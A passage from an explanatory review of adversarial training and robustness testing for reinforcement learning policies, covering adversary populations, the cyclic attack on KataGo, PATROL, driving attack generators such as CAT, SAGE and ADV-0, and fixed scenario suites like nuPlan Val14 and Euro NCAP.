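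| The driver forgets | Practice against later attacks erases the defence against earlier ones | A saved early adversary, which the driver had learned to beat, beats the final driver |

The causes can occur together. The tests for a local equilibrium and for lost exploration also overlap, because enough randomness can move an adversary out of a local equilibrium.

### Wind from the north or the south

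Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the mixing problem using a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls whether the wind blows from the north or the south. If the adversary follows a fixed rule, the robot learns which wind to expect in each situation and leans against it. Wind from the other side then pushes the robot the way it is already leaning, and even calm air may unbalance it.

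Making the adversary random doesn't help if it draws a new force at every step, as adversaries in this kind of training usually do. The robot can still predict the forces if they vary little, and if they vary a lot, gusts from the two sides mostly cancel. Suppose the wind pushes with a force of 1 at each of 100 steps. If a separate coin toss decides the side at each step, the net force typically adds up to about 10 (the square root of 100). If one toss decides the side for the whole episode, it adds up to 100. The steady wind topples the robot, but an adversary that draws every gust separately almost never produces it.

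In symbols, the robot should be trained for

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\;\psi\sim q}\big[J(\theta,\psi)\big],$$

where p and q are probability distributions over whole policies. Each player draws a policy before the episode and keeps it until the end. Co-training with one adversary looks for a single θ and a single ψ instead, and there may be no such pair from which neither player wants to move.

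To fix this, Vinitsky and colleagues train with a population of adversaries. The computer picks one at random before each episode, and each adversary learns only from its own episodes. If the robot starts leaning against a north wind, another adversary can gain by blowing from the south. This also works in the example of the car and the obstacle. A driver that meets a left-blocker in half its episodes and a right-blocker in the other half earns 0.5 on average by passing and 0.6 by waiting, so it learns to wait, which is the policy with the best worst case.

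### Three adversaries instead of one

The researchers tested this on simulated robots that hop or run. The adversary could disturb each of a robot's actions by up to a quarter of the robot's maximum effort. Robots trained with one adversary did very badly against adversaries from other training runs, but those trained with three did well against the adversaries from every run.

This could mean that the robots were more robust, or that the adversaries were weaker, since three adversaries shared the same number of training steps. To find out which, the researchers changed something no adversary controlled, the friction on different parts of the robots' bodies. Each entry in the table is the average reward in these tests over ten training runs.

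| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one raised the hopping robot's reward by 75 per cent, but the running Half-Cheetah's by only 7 per cent and the four-legged Ant's by 2 per cent. The tests changed the friction, which the adversaries couldn't do, so these scores don't measure exploitability.

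The hopping robot's reward in the friction tests rose with up to three adversaries, then roughly declined as more were added, up to the eleven that fit in the computers' memory. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary then had too little practice, so the robot learned to beat poor opponents. *DiffFP* (2025) describes this as a general problem, in which the population fills up with under-trained policies when the computing budget cuts each adversary's training short. This may also explain why collisions in the highway study rose between 25 and 50 adversaries.

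Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a convincing theory of why several adversaries help. The population may approximate the mixture that a single adversary can't represent, or a larger group may simply be more likely to contain one strong adversary. They suggest giving a single adversary its own source of randomness so it could choose a side for a whole episode. If it then worked as well as three, the inability to mix would be the likely cause. The swaps alone can't show whether it is, because a robot and its adversary in a local equilibrium would also do badly when separated.

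### The runner that learned one defence

In the running game described earlier, Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against one adversary, and new adversaries then beat it by tripping it. These new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the extra training didn't create the weakness. The first adversary had probably found an easier way to win and had little reason to look for another. An adversary in co-training can stop exploring for the same reason, and the driver then gets no practice against the attacks the adversary missed.

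The extra training did remove one kind of weakness. The original runner lost 86 per cent of episodes to the first adversary when it could see the adversary's position, but won 99 per cent when the researchers hid that position. Hiding a normal opponent's position had the opposite effect, raising the opponent's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent. The first adversary therefore won because the sight of its odd poses disrupted the runner. After the extra training, attackers had to physically block the runner. Gleave and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that repeated rounds of training might protect against a range of adversaries.

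But after training only against the adversary, the runner could no longer cope with its normal opponent. A second version, trained against either the adversary or the normal opponent at random in each episode, lost much less of this ability. The normal opponent won 57 per cent of episodes against it, compared with 48 per cent against the original runner. New adversaries beat this version too, so mixing in old opponents can preserve old skills without protecting against new adversaries.

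Forgetting probably didn't cause the original runner's weakness, since the runner had trained against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent and so kept meeting earlier threats. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the runner and its opponent had not reached a true equilibrium, because an adversary did better against the runner than the opponent had. The two may have reached a local equilibrium, or their training may have been unfinished. Training the old opponent further against the frozen runner would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

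### Why more rounds can go in circles

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that alternating attack and repair for many rounds can fail even in a very simple game. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who trains fully against the opponent's current habit switches to always showing one side. The opponent then switches in response, and the cycle never ends.

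The same thing happens with the car and the obstacle. The driver learns to pass on the right when it trains against an adversary that blocks the left. The next adversary blocks the right, so the driver learns to pass on the left and then loses to the first adversary. Each new driver scores 1 against the adversary it has just trained with and 0 against the next one. Waiting has the best worst-case score, but the driver never learns to wait because passing on the open side scores higher against either adversary alone.

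Keeping the old blockers in training breaks the cycle because the driver then has to prepare for both at once. Smaller training steps may also make the switching less abrupt, so real co-training won't necessarily cycle this cleanly. Mei and colleagues point out that a driving policy's ability to handle particular scenes fluctuates as it learns, while standard training keeps sampling all scenes with equal probability. They don't report replaying saved adversaries, which would show whether the policy forgets how to handle whole attacks.

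### How much robustness does a large population buy?

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested policies trained against populations of opponents by training new adversaries against them, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues only swapped existing ones. Czempin and Gleave also gave every opponent as many training steps as the policy it was meant to strengthen, so that those in a large population wouldn't be under-trained.

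In laser tag, the first of their two games, they trained policies against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, and trained others for comparison by self-play, in which a policy plays against itself. They trained five policies per condition and then three attackers against each policy, for a total of 15 attackers per condition. The policies trained for 25 million steps and the attackers for up to 50 million.

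Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating the self-play policies, and almost twice as many to start beating policies trained with 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the attackers more, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as populations grew.

This protection required about 2 billion training steps, roughly 80 times as many as self-play, because one policy and 80 opponents each trained for 25 million steps. It added at most about 15 million steps to an attacker's training, which still totalled less than 1.5 per cent of the defender's. The population only delayed the exploit, since attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained policies too.

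After 20 million steps, attackers of the self-play policies got worse on average while attackers of the population-trained policies kept improving, so self-play looked more robust by the end. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against self-play policies was less stable. A tester can avoid this problem by saving each attacker at regular intervals and keeping its most harmful version, because the weakness it found is real even if the attacker later gets worse.

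The other game, Simple Push, takes place on a plane with two landmarks. One player knows which landmark is the target and tries to stay near it while keeping the second player away. The second player has to work out the target from the first player's movements. Training with two opponents made a policy significantly more robust than self-play did, and 4, 8 or 16 opponents were no better than two. Attackers had to train for at least as many steps as the policy before they did better against it than its training opponents, and even with twice as many steps as the policy, their attack was not particularly strong.

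The researchers think two were enough in Simple Push because it has only a handful of basic strategies, while laser tag allows more variation. If so, how large a population a driving policy needs depends less on the size of the simulated world than on how many different ways there are to cause trouble, and nobody knows that number for a busy junction.

More elaborate populations have since had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of league training and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in the fighting game Street Fighter. In league training, some members of the population specialise in finding the main policy's weaknesses. PSRO repeatedly adds a new policy trained against a mixture of the old ones. The strongest policy from each method faced newly trained attackers. Almost all were harder to exploit than the policy the methods started from, which had trained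 in the single-player version of the game, but no method learned a policy that was safe from exploitation.

### Three failed defences in Go

A robust policy should be easier to build for Go than for driving. Go programs play far better than people, the rules limit the moves available each turn, and because the game is zero-sum, a program in principle sacrifices nothing by being robust. Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore used the Go program KataGo to test three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

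Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that an adversary could beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although the same adversary loses to amateur players. It wins with a cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to detect that the adversary is about to capture it.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already adopted the first, which was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings, initially 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent. For the second, they ran nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. For the third, they built a program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, in case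 the convolutional network caused the weakness.

The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence. Search is the number of look-ahead steps the defended program made before each move, and more search usually makes it stronger. Compute is the total computation used to train the adversary, including the older adversary it started from, as a share of that used to train the defended program.

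| Defence | Search per move | Adversary's compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from outside the series | 512 | 5% | 81% |
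| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The last compute figure looks high because the transformer program had relatively little training and the adversary was adapted from an older one that took a lot of compute to train. Adapting the older adversary took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the program.

#### What the nine rounds reveal about the causes

The nine-round defence comes closest to co-training. With at least 16 search steps per move, the final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so forgetting doesn't explain its losses. Tseng and colleagues attribute its continued success against earlier adversaries to the training data, which still included games from every earlier round.

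There is better evidence that some training adversaries got stuck. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did fairly poorly against the latest program, so the defence seemed to be working. But the adversary from the ninth round, which trained for longer, beat those programs too. The researchers conclude that those programs were no more robust than the final one and that the adversaries trained against them had stopped at local optima.

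The program also failed to generalise, a problem that the four causes don't quite cover. Most of the effective new attacks still used a ring, but with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside it. These differences look slight to people, and an amateur can defend against all of these attacks in much the same way. The program learned to handle the rings it had met without learning a general defence. If a driving policy learns in this way, even an adversary that explores well may have to show it nearly every variant of a dangerous manoeuvre.

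The defence gave some protection. The adversary from outside the series won 81 per cent of games when the defended program made 512 search steps per move, but only 4 per cent when it made 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them. The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play, and the undefended KataGo beat it in 66 per cent of games when both made 4,096 search steps per move.

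### Could training aim for the equilibrium directly?

Self-play can't guarantee an equilibrium in a finite amount of training, and policies that are not at equilibrium are exploitable, as *SUB-PLAY* (2024) notes. Guo and colleagues designed PATROL to search for the equilibrium itself. Their argument starts from the definition. If π* and ψ* are the driver and adversary at a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, then

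$$J(\pi,\psi^*)\;\le\;J(\pi^*,\psi^*)\;\le\;J(\pi^*,\psi)\qquad\text{for all }\pi\text{ and }\psi.$$

The right-hand inequality means that no adversary, old or new, can push the driver's return below its equilibrium value. The left-hand inequality means that no other driver would do better against ψ*. The driver's exploitability is therefore zero.

PATROL keeps several policies for each player. In every round, each policy trains against the opposing policy that currently harms it most, instead of the latest one or a random one. In the main experiments, each player had only two policies. PATROL found the known equilibrium in seven small games, including matching pennies. Four older methods settled at a fixed point in at most 5 of 14 cases.

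The researchers then trained new attackers against PATROL's policies in six larger games, including simulated sumo, table tennis and the strategy game StarCraft II. On average, the new attackers won less often than the policies' training opponents. Guo and colleagues interpret this as confirming their guarantee. But attackers that win less often than the training opponent have not found the best response, so a weak search could also explain the result. The researchers also used the same attacker settings against every policy, and Andam and colleagues found that settings that work against one defence often fail against another.

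The guarantee itself depends on several assumptions:

- There are exactly two players, who act at the same time, and one's gain is the other's loss.
- Rewards are bounded, and the expected return changes smoothly as the policies change.
- The training steps are small enough, and there are enough episodes to estimate returns accurately.

The theorem describes where training ends up in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a policy from a particular finite run. It also doesn't guarantee a particular win rate, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. A policy at equilibrium can still lose often if the game favours its opponent.

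In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) later tested a case outside these assumptions. They attacked a PATROL-trained soldier in a one-on-one StarCraft II battle by adding neutral soldiers that took no direct part in the fight. The trained soldier won 98 per cent of battles without an attack and 82 per cent under attack. When the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, its win rate fell to 38 per cent. The theorem covers only two players, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the result matters for driving because the number of nearby cars keeps changing.

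### Do these causes apply to driving?

Another car has fewer ways to affect a driving policy than a humanoid has to affect its opponent, so co-training may leave fewer openings in driving. Gleave and colleagues' attack worked much less well in sumo between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers describe the adversary's joints, than in sumo between humanoids, where 24 numbers do. In the game Simple Push, Czempin and Gleave's attack failed until they let the players send each other meaningless symbols, which gave the attacker another way to confuse its victim. The attack worked with 50 different symbols but not with fewer than 25.

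A policy with few inputs can still be vulnerable to new adversaries. The follower in the highway study observed only three numbers, yet newly trained front cars made it crash. A policy that drives from camera images has far more inputs that another car can influence.

Limiting each action doesn't necessarily limit the number of strategies, either. A front car can only speed up or slow down, but it can do so in many sequences. In the highway study, collisions kept falling as the number of co-trained adversaries rose from one to 25, whereas two opponents were enough in Simple Push. Car-following may have more distinct attacks than we would expect when the front car controls only its speed, but the extra adversaries may also have helped by raising the chance of including a good one.

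It is less clear what follows from other drivers rarely being hostile. Czempin and Gleave argue that policies trained in zero-sum games should be harder to exploit than policies that have learned to cooperate, since cooperation can itself be exploited. So a driving policy that relies on others to keep to their lanes may be more vulnerable to a hostile car than a policy trained in a zero-sum game is to its opponent.

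Odd behaviour that nobody designed as an attack may rarely trigger the weaknesses that co-training leaves. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of episodes against Gleave and colleagues' runner, while the trained adversary won 86 per cent. A careless driver may likewise fail to trigger a weakness that a trained adversary would find. But this pattern does not hold in every task, since random or motionless opponents won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of episodes in a simulated penalty shoot-out.

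Hardening can also do more harm in driving than in Go. A policy that always drives as if others were hostile may become too slow for normal traffic, like the follower that stayed 21 seconds behind. Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in another StarCraft II battle, where retraining against fixed attackers raised the defenders' win rate from 0 to 80 per cent under attack but lowered it from 95 to 35 per cent when nobody attacked.

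The closest parallel to the runner's extra training is the one-off hardening in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The hardened driver did better against the old adversaries. The runner did too, yet it remained just as vulnerable to new ones, so the driver's improvement doesn't show that it would resist new adversaries. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* reports that even in methods that keep updating the traffic, drivers still tend to do best against the generator they trained with.

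Nobody has shown which of the four causes was at work in the highway study. The benefit of more adversaries is consistent with an inability to mix strategies, but also with a population that happened to include better explorers. Kuutti and colleagues trained new front cars from scratch, but did not report replaying saved early ones or training the old ones further against the frozen follower. Both tests would be easy to run in a simulator, and together they would show whether the follower had forgotten earlier attacks or its adversaries had failed to find better ones.

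## Can adversaries trained against other policies stand in for new ones?

Training new adversaries against every frozen policy takes time, so many driving papers reuse attack methods they already have. They take several driving policies, each trained with a different attack method, and test every policy against every method. The results form a cross-evaluation table, with policies as rows and attacks as columns. Here is an invented example, showing the percentage of episodes that end in a crash:

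| Driving policy | Sudden-braking attack | Cut-in attack | Most harmful admissible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained against sudden braking | 5 | 20 | 90 |
| B, trained against cut-ins | 25 | 6 | 40 |

A real table would not have the last column, because nobody knows those numbers. The diagonal entries (5 and 6) are as ambiguous as any other training score, because each policy faces the adversary it trained with. The 20 and the 25 come from transferred adversaries.

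Comparisons within a column are fair in the sense that both policies face the same attack method. Comparisons along a row are harder to interpret. Policy A may crash more often against cut-ins because it has overfitted to sudden braking, or because cut-ins are harder for any driver. Combining all four entries helps to separate these explanations. If c<sub>ij</sub> is the crash rate of the policy trained against attack i when it meets attack j, let

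$$S=(c_{12}+c_{21})-(c_{11}+c_{22}).$$

If one attack is stronger or one policy is better by a fixed amount, that amount appears once in each bracket and cancels. A clearly positive S therefore suggests that policies have specialised in their own attacks. In the example, S is 45 − 11 = 34 percentage points.

The table can still miss a policy's worst weakness. Policy A has the lower average crash rate, 12.5 per cent compared with 15.5, but its worst-case crash rate is much higher. Neither attacker searched for A's remaining weaknesses after A had finished learning. Adding attackers to the table can raise the highest crash rate in A's row but not lower it, and that rate may stay far below the worst case if none of them trained against A.

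### How far does the attack adapt?

Attacks that look alike in a table may adapt to the tested policy to very different degrees.

| Kind of attack | What the tester reuses | What changes for each policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stored paths | Complete paths of the hostile vehicle | Nothing |
| Fixed generator | A network that proposes paths | Which of its proposals the hostile vehicle follows |
| Retrained generator | At most the network's starting parameters | The network's parameters and the choice of path |

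Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, describe a fixed generator that later papers often use for comparison. It starts from a nine-second recorded scene. A pretrained network takes the map and the first second of traffic and proposes 32 paths for one other vehicle, each with a probability. The software also keeps the five most recent paths that the driving policy took in that scene. It then picks the proposal i with the highest score

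$$p_i\sum_{j}q_j\,\alpha^{k_{ij}}.$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the proposal's probability in ordinary traffic, q<sub>j</sub> is the probability of the policy's stored path j, and k<sub>ij</sub> is the first time step at which the two vehicles would overlap. The constant α is 0.99, so later collisions count slightly less. The term is zero if the vehicles never overlap. The hostile vehicle follows the chosen path while the policy drives through the scene.

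CAT's network never changes, but the path it selects depends on how the tested policy drives. Against a car that replayed its recorded path, the attack succeeded in 91 per cent of scenes whether CAT used one stored run or five, as expected, since every run is the same. Against a rule-based driver that reacts to traffic, success rose from 71 per cent with one run to 86 per cent with five. Against a policy trained by reinforcement learning, it rose from 62 to 69 per cent.

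Zhang and colleagues also compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, though for training rather than testing. One group of policies trained on attacks prepared in advance against the recorded car's path. Another trained on attacks that CAT generated against the learning policy as it changed. The researchers then used CAT to generate new attacks against each finished policy in 100 unseen scenes. The first group crashed in 37.0 per cent of the scenes, the second in 28.2 per cent, and policies with no adversarial training in 43.3 per cent. Attacks aimed at the recorded car's path were apparently less useful for training, perhaps because many of them missed the policy that was learning.

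CAT fixes the hostile car's path before the episode starts, so a policy that brakes a little earlier than in its stored runs may avoid a collision. The front cars in the highway study, by contrast, could choose a new acceleration at every step. Even the best choice among CAT's 32 paths could therefore do less harm than a hostile car that reacts to the driver.

### Signs of overfitting with SAGE

SAGE, the generator in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, consists of two fine-tuned copies of one traffic model. One copy favours dangerous paths and the other favours realistic ones. Mixing their parameters gives

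$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}},$$

so a tester can make the traffic more aggressive by raising λ, without further training. SAGE then ranks the resulting paths by how dangerous and how realistic they are and uses the best one.

The researchers trained policies with SAGE, with CAT, with a hand-written attack and with replayed traffic only. These are the collision rates in per cent:

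| Policy trained with | SAGE attack | CAT attack | Hand-written attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31 | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| CAT | 37 | 29.8 | 38.9 |
| Hand-written attack | 33 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| Replayed traffic | 44 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

The lowest collision rate in every column is on the diagonal. The policies trained on replayed traffic had nearly the same collision rate under all three attacks, so the attacks seem about equally strong against a policy that hasn't trained against any of them. S is 14.6 percentage points for CAT and the hand-written attack, which suggests that policies overfitted to at least one of them. For the two pairs that include SAGE, S is only 6.9 and 6.1 points. The entries involved have standard deviations of 2 to 5 points, so these smaller values could easily be noise.

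The collision rates also don't show how far or how fast the policies drove. Under the three attacks, policies trained with the hand-written attack completed only 50 to 57 per cent of the route, compared with 66 to 69 per cent for those trained with SAGE. The policies trained with the hand-written attack also drove about a third more slowly in SAGE's scenes. Some of their apparent safety may therefore come from caution, as with the follower that stayed 21 seconds behind.

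### How ADV-0 retrains its attacker

ADV-0 is the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*. Its generator also proposes 32 paths per scene, but co-training keeps changing the generator's parameters. ADV-0 estimates the driving policy's return geometrically, by comparing each proposal with up to five of the policy's recent paths. The estimate adds up the policy's progress along the route, adds 10 points for finishing, and subtracts 10 for a collision or for leaving the road.

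The software then pairs up proposals from the same scene whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and whose paths are more than 2 metres apart. The preferred path in each pair, Y<sub>w</sub>, is the one that leaves the driving policy with the lower return, and Y<sub>l</sub> is the other. Training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_w)}{G_0(Y_w)}-\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_l)}{G_0(Y_l)}\right]\right),$$

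where G<sub>ψ</sub>(Y) is the probability that the current generator assigns to path Y, G<sub>0</sub>(Y) is the probability under the original traffic model, τ is a positive constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the more harmful path gains probability relative to the less harmful one. Mei and colleagues used the same method with preferences set by an expert driver, whereas ADV-0's depend on the current driving policy and change as it learns.

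### What the ADV-0 comparison found

The researchers trained policies on 400 recorded scenes, using six reinforcement learning algorithms with five seeds each, and tested them on 100 other scenes. The crash rates below are percentages averaged over all six algorithms.

| Policy trained with | ADV-0 attack | CAT attack | SAGE attack | Hand-written attack | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
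| ADV-0 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 15.9 |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 16.7 |
| CAT | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Hand-written attack | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| Replayed traffic | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 20.9 |

The ADV-0 policies had the lowest crash rate in every column, including the columns for attacks that other policies had trained against. With all six algorithms, the ADV-0 policies crashed less often under the ADV-0 attack than the CAT policies, which crashed less often than the replay-trained ones. The gap between the ADV-0 and replay-trained policies varied a lot by algorithm, though. It was 3.5 percentage points with GRPO and 15 with PPO.

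Unlike the SAGE results, these show no sign that policies specialised in their own attacks. For CAT and the hand-written attack, S is −2.0 points here, compared with 14.6 in the SAGE study. Both studies used the same simulator and source of recorded scenes, so it is unclear why their results differ. A policy's advantage against its own attack may depend on training details that a cross-evaluation table doesn't include.

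The attack columns are also less independent than they look, because ADV-0, CAT and SAGE all start from the same pretrained prediction network, DenseTNT. If DenseTNT rarely proposes a certain manoeuvre, all three attacks may miss it, and a policy could do well in all three columns while still being vulnerable to that manoeuvre.

#### Which policy did each attacker train against?

The crash rates of 28.9, 33.2 and 37.4 per cent in the ADV-0 column almost certainly come from a fixed generator that searched anew for each policy, rather than one that learned to attack each policy. The returns and safety costs in that column exactly match those that the paper lists elsewhere for an attacker without preference learning. According to the appendix, that attacker is the original pretrained network combined with a search for the most harmful of its proposals.

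A separate comparison does use a generator with preference learning. Switching to this stronger attacker cut the average return of the fully co-trained policies from 44.60 to 43.47, or 2.5 per cent. The average return of the policies trained without preference learning fell from 41.03 to 39.01, or 4.9 per cent. The researchers take this to confirm that an evolving attacker makes the policy cover more of its weaknesses.

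The strength of this evidence depends on which policy the stronger attacker trained against, which the paper doesn't specify. If it was the attacker from co-training, a smaller drop would be expected for the first group, because only that group had practised against it. The drops also differ by only 0.9 points of return, while the standard deviations between seeds range from 0.8 to 1.9. The paper doesn't describe freezing each finished policy and retraining the generator against it, so no cell in either comparison can count as a test against a fresh best response.

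#### How much might retraining add?

Another experiment gives a rough idea. Its target was a PPO policy trained on replayed traffic:

| Attack | Crash rate | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator, path chosen by its likelihood in traffic | 12.5% | 52.1 |
| Original generator, path chosen for its harm | 36.3% | 42.0 |
| Average of six fine-tuned generators, path chosen for its harm | 40.7% | 39.1 |

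Most of the harm came from searching among the original proposals, and fine-tuning added 4.4 percentage points to the crash rate. Each of the six generators is named after a learning algorithm, presumably that of the driving policy it trained against. Crash rates ranged from 39.1 per cent with the generator labelled PPO to 42.0 per cent with the one labelled GRPO. If the labels do mean this, a transferred generator did slightly more harm than one trained against a policy of the same type.

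But this target had no adversarial training, so it probably had weaknesses that almost any adversary could exploit. Co-training may remove those and leave only weaknesses that take a more specialised adversary to exploit. These results may therefore understate how much retraining the adversary would help against a co-trained policy.

Simulating every proposal from the fixed generator before choosing one would also give a stronger test, without any retraining. The ADV-0 paper checked its geometric estimates by simulating all 32 proposals in 20 scenes, at four stages of training and with five seeds, for a total of 12,800 runs. The estimates identified the most harmful proposal 61 per cent of the time. The policy's average return was 29.9 against the paths chosen using the estimates, compared with 27.6 against the most harmful paths and 43.2 against random ones.

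ADV-0's attacker also aims to lower the policy's return, so it isn't the best choice for finding the highest crash rate. In the same check, the paths it chose caused crashes in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for paths chosen only for collisions. ADV-0 caused more failures of other kinds, 21 per cent compared with 8 per cent.

Training time alone doesn't seem to rule out testing each policy against a newly trained adversary. Co-training took 4.5 hours on two GPUs without preference learning and 5.9 hours with it. If retraining the generator against a frozen policy takes about as long as all its updates during co-training, retraining would add only an hour or two per policy.

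### Cross-play with other drivers

Cross-play tests a policy with partners or opponents from other training runs. In driving, these may be ordinary drivers with no reason to cause a crash. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind for NOMAD, a method that adapts a driving policy to a new city by self-play on the city's map. Each car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road.

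In the main test, a policy from Boston drove in Singapore. Adaptation reduced the share of episodes that failed with a collision from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. However, the same policy controlled every moving vehicle, so the cars may have avoided each other by relying on habits that other drivers don't share. The cross-play test checks for this by testing whether independently trained policies follow consistent conventions.

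Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can move to its own left or its own right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right, and crash otherwise. Suppose also that half of training runs settle on left and half on right. Every policy then passes copies of itself safely, but two policies from randomly chosen runs crash half the time, a problem that cross-play would expose and self-play would miss.

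Good cross-play results don't rule out serious weaknesses. If every run had settled on moving right, cross-play would produce no crashes, but a hostile driver could cause one every time by moving to its own left. NOMAD training doesn't reward this manoeuvre, because the policy would lose points in the crash too. NOMAD policies also start from one that imitates human drivers and are penalised for departing from it, which probably makes their conventions more alike. This is useful for ordinary driving, but it makes them less varied as test opponents.

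The swaps in robot control by Vinitsky and colleagues were a harsher form of cross-play, because the swapped opponents had trained to do harm.

### When to use a transferred adversary first

A transferred adversary is a sensible first test when a tester wants to reject weak policies without much computation. The tester can start with stored paths, then use a fixed generator that runs a new search, and retrain an attacker only against the policies that survive. With five stored runs per scene, CAT took about 3.3 seconds to generate an attack, or less than six minutes for 100 scenes.

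Reused adversaries are most useful when they differ from the training adversary and from each other. A front car that learned to brake suddenly and a generator that proposes cut-ins are more likely to expose different weaknesses than three generators built on the same prediction network.

A policy that passes these tests still needs to be tested against a newly trained adversary, because the reused ones may be poorly matched to it. This may have happened with the replacement policies that Xiao and colleagues tested. The search for the new adversary can include both the training adversary and the strongest transferred adversary as candidates.

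## What do fixed scenario suites show that new adversaries do not, and the reverse?

A fixed scenario suite puts every policy through the same situations, which the tester chose in advance. These situations don't adapt to a policy's weaknesses, so the suite is a poor way to find the worst case. But it can include hazards that an adversary has no reason to look for or is unable to create.

### How nuPlan Val14 scores a policy

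nuPlan is a driving simulator that starts from recorded traffic. Its most widely used test set, Val14, contains 1,118 scenes of 14 types. According to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), these include 100 scenes that begin with a left turn, 70 with a lane change, 53 in which the car waits for a pedestrian and 14 in which it drives behind a long vehicle. The tested policy takes over the recorded car. The test has two versions, as *Mosaic* (2026) describes. In one, the other vehicles replay their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. In the other, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

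Each scene gets a score of

$$M\cdot\frac{5R+5C+4V+2F}{16}.$$

M drops to 0 after a serious safety violation, such as an at-fault collision, and the car then loses its whole score for that scene. R measures progress along the route, C the time to collision, V compliance with speed limits and F comfort, each between 0 and 1. The weights come from *CaRL* (2025), which describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A car that only comes too close to others loses at most 5/16 of its score. The final result is the average over all scenes, times 100, so rare situations have little effect on it. A policy that failed all 14 long-vehicle scenes would lose only about 1.3 points.

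Val14 has become so easy that it no longer separates good planners. A rule-based planner called PDM assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current speed, compares 15 ways of following its lane and picks the best. It can't change lanes, yet it scores 92.1. *CaRL* notes that errors in the simulation usually make a perfect 100 impossible.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced BehaviorBench, which has 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 chosen for features such as crossing paths, near-collisions and dense traffic. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The choice of scenes can reverse a ranking. On the Val14 benchmark, a self-play policy scored 67.2, far below PDM, but in BehaviorBench's chosen scenes with IDM traffic, a self-play policy scored 45.1 and PDM scored 24.1.

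A suite can also expose overfitting if it includes unfamiliar traffic. In BehaviorBench, self-play policies caused almost no collisions when the other cars also used a self-play policy. Among IDM cars, their collision rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness in nuPlan by replacing its IDM cars with a learned traffic model.

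### How Euro NCAP tests emergency braking

Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe. It tests real cars on a track and examines emergency braking and collision warnings rather than complete driving policies. In one test from Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the car follows a dummy vehicle at a one-second headway until the dummy brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The test covers 11 speeds, from 30 to 130 kilometres per hour, and seven sideways positions of the dummy.

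The manufacturer predicts a result for every combination, from green (no collision, full marks) to red (no marks). Euro NCAP then checks five at random, three from the standard part of the grid and two from a harder part. It also adds one randomly chosen variation to the standard tests. For example, the dummy may brake 2 metres per second squared harder or more gently, or the headway may change by half a second.

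The same test previously had only four cases. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a system tuned to such a narrow test can score well but do worse after small, realistic changes. Palao told Auto Express that some manufacturers had been tuning their systems for the tests instead of for real driving. Euro NCAP now plans to update its protocols every three years.

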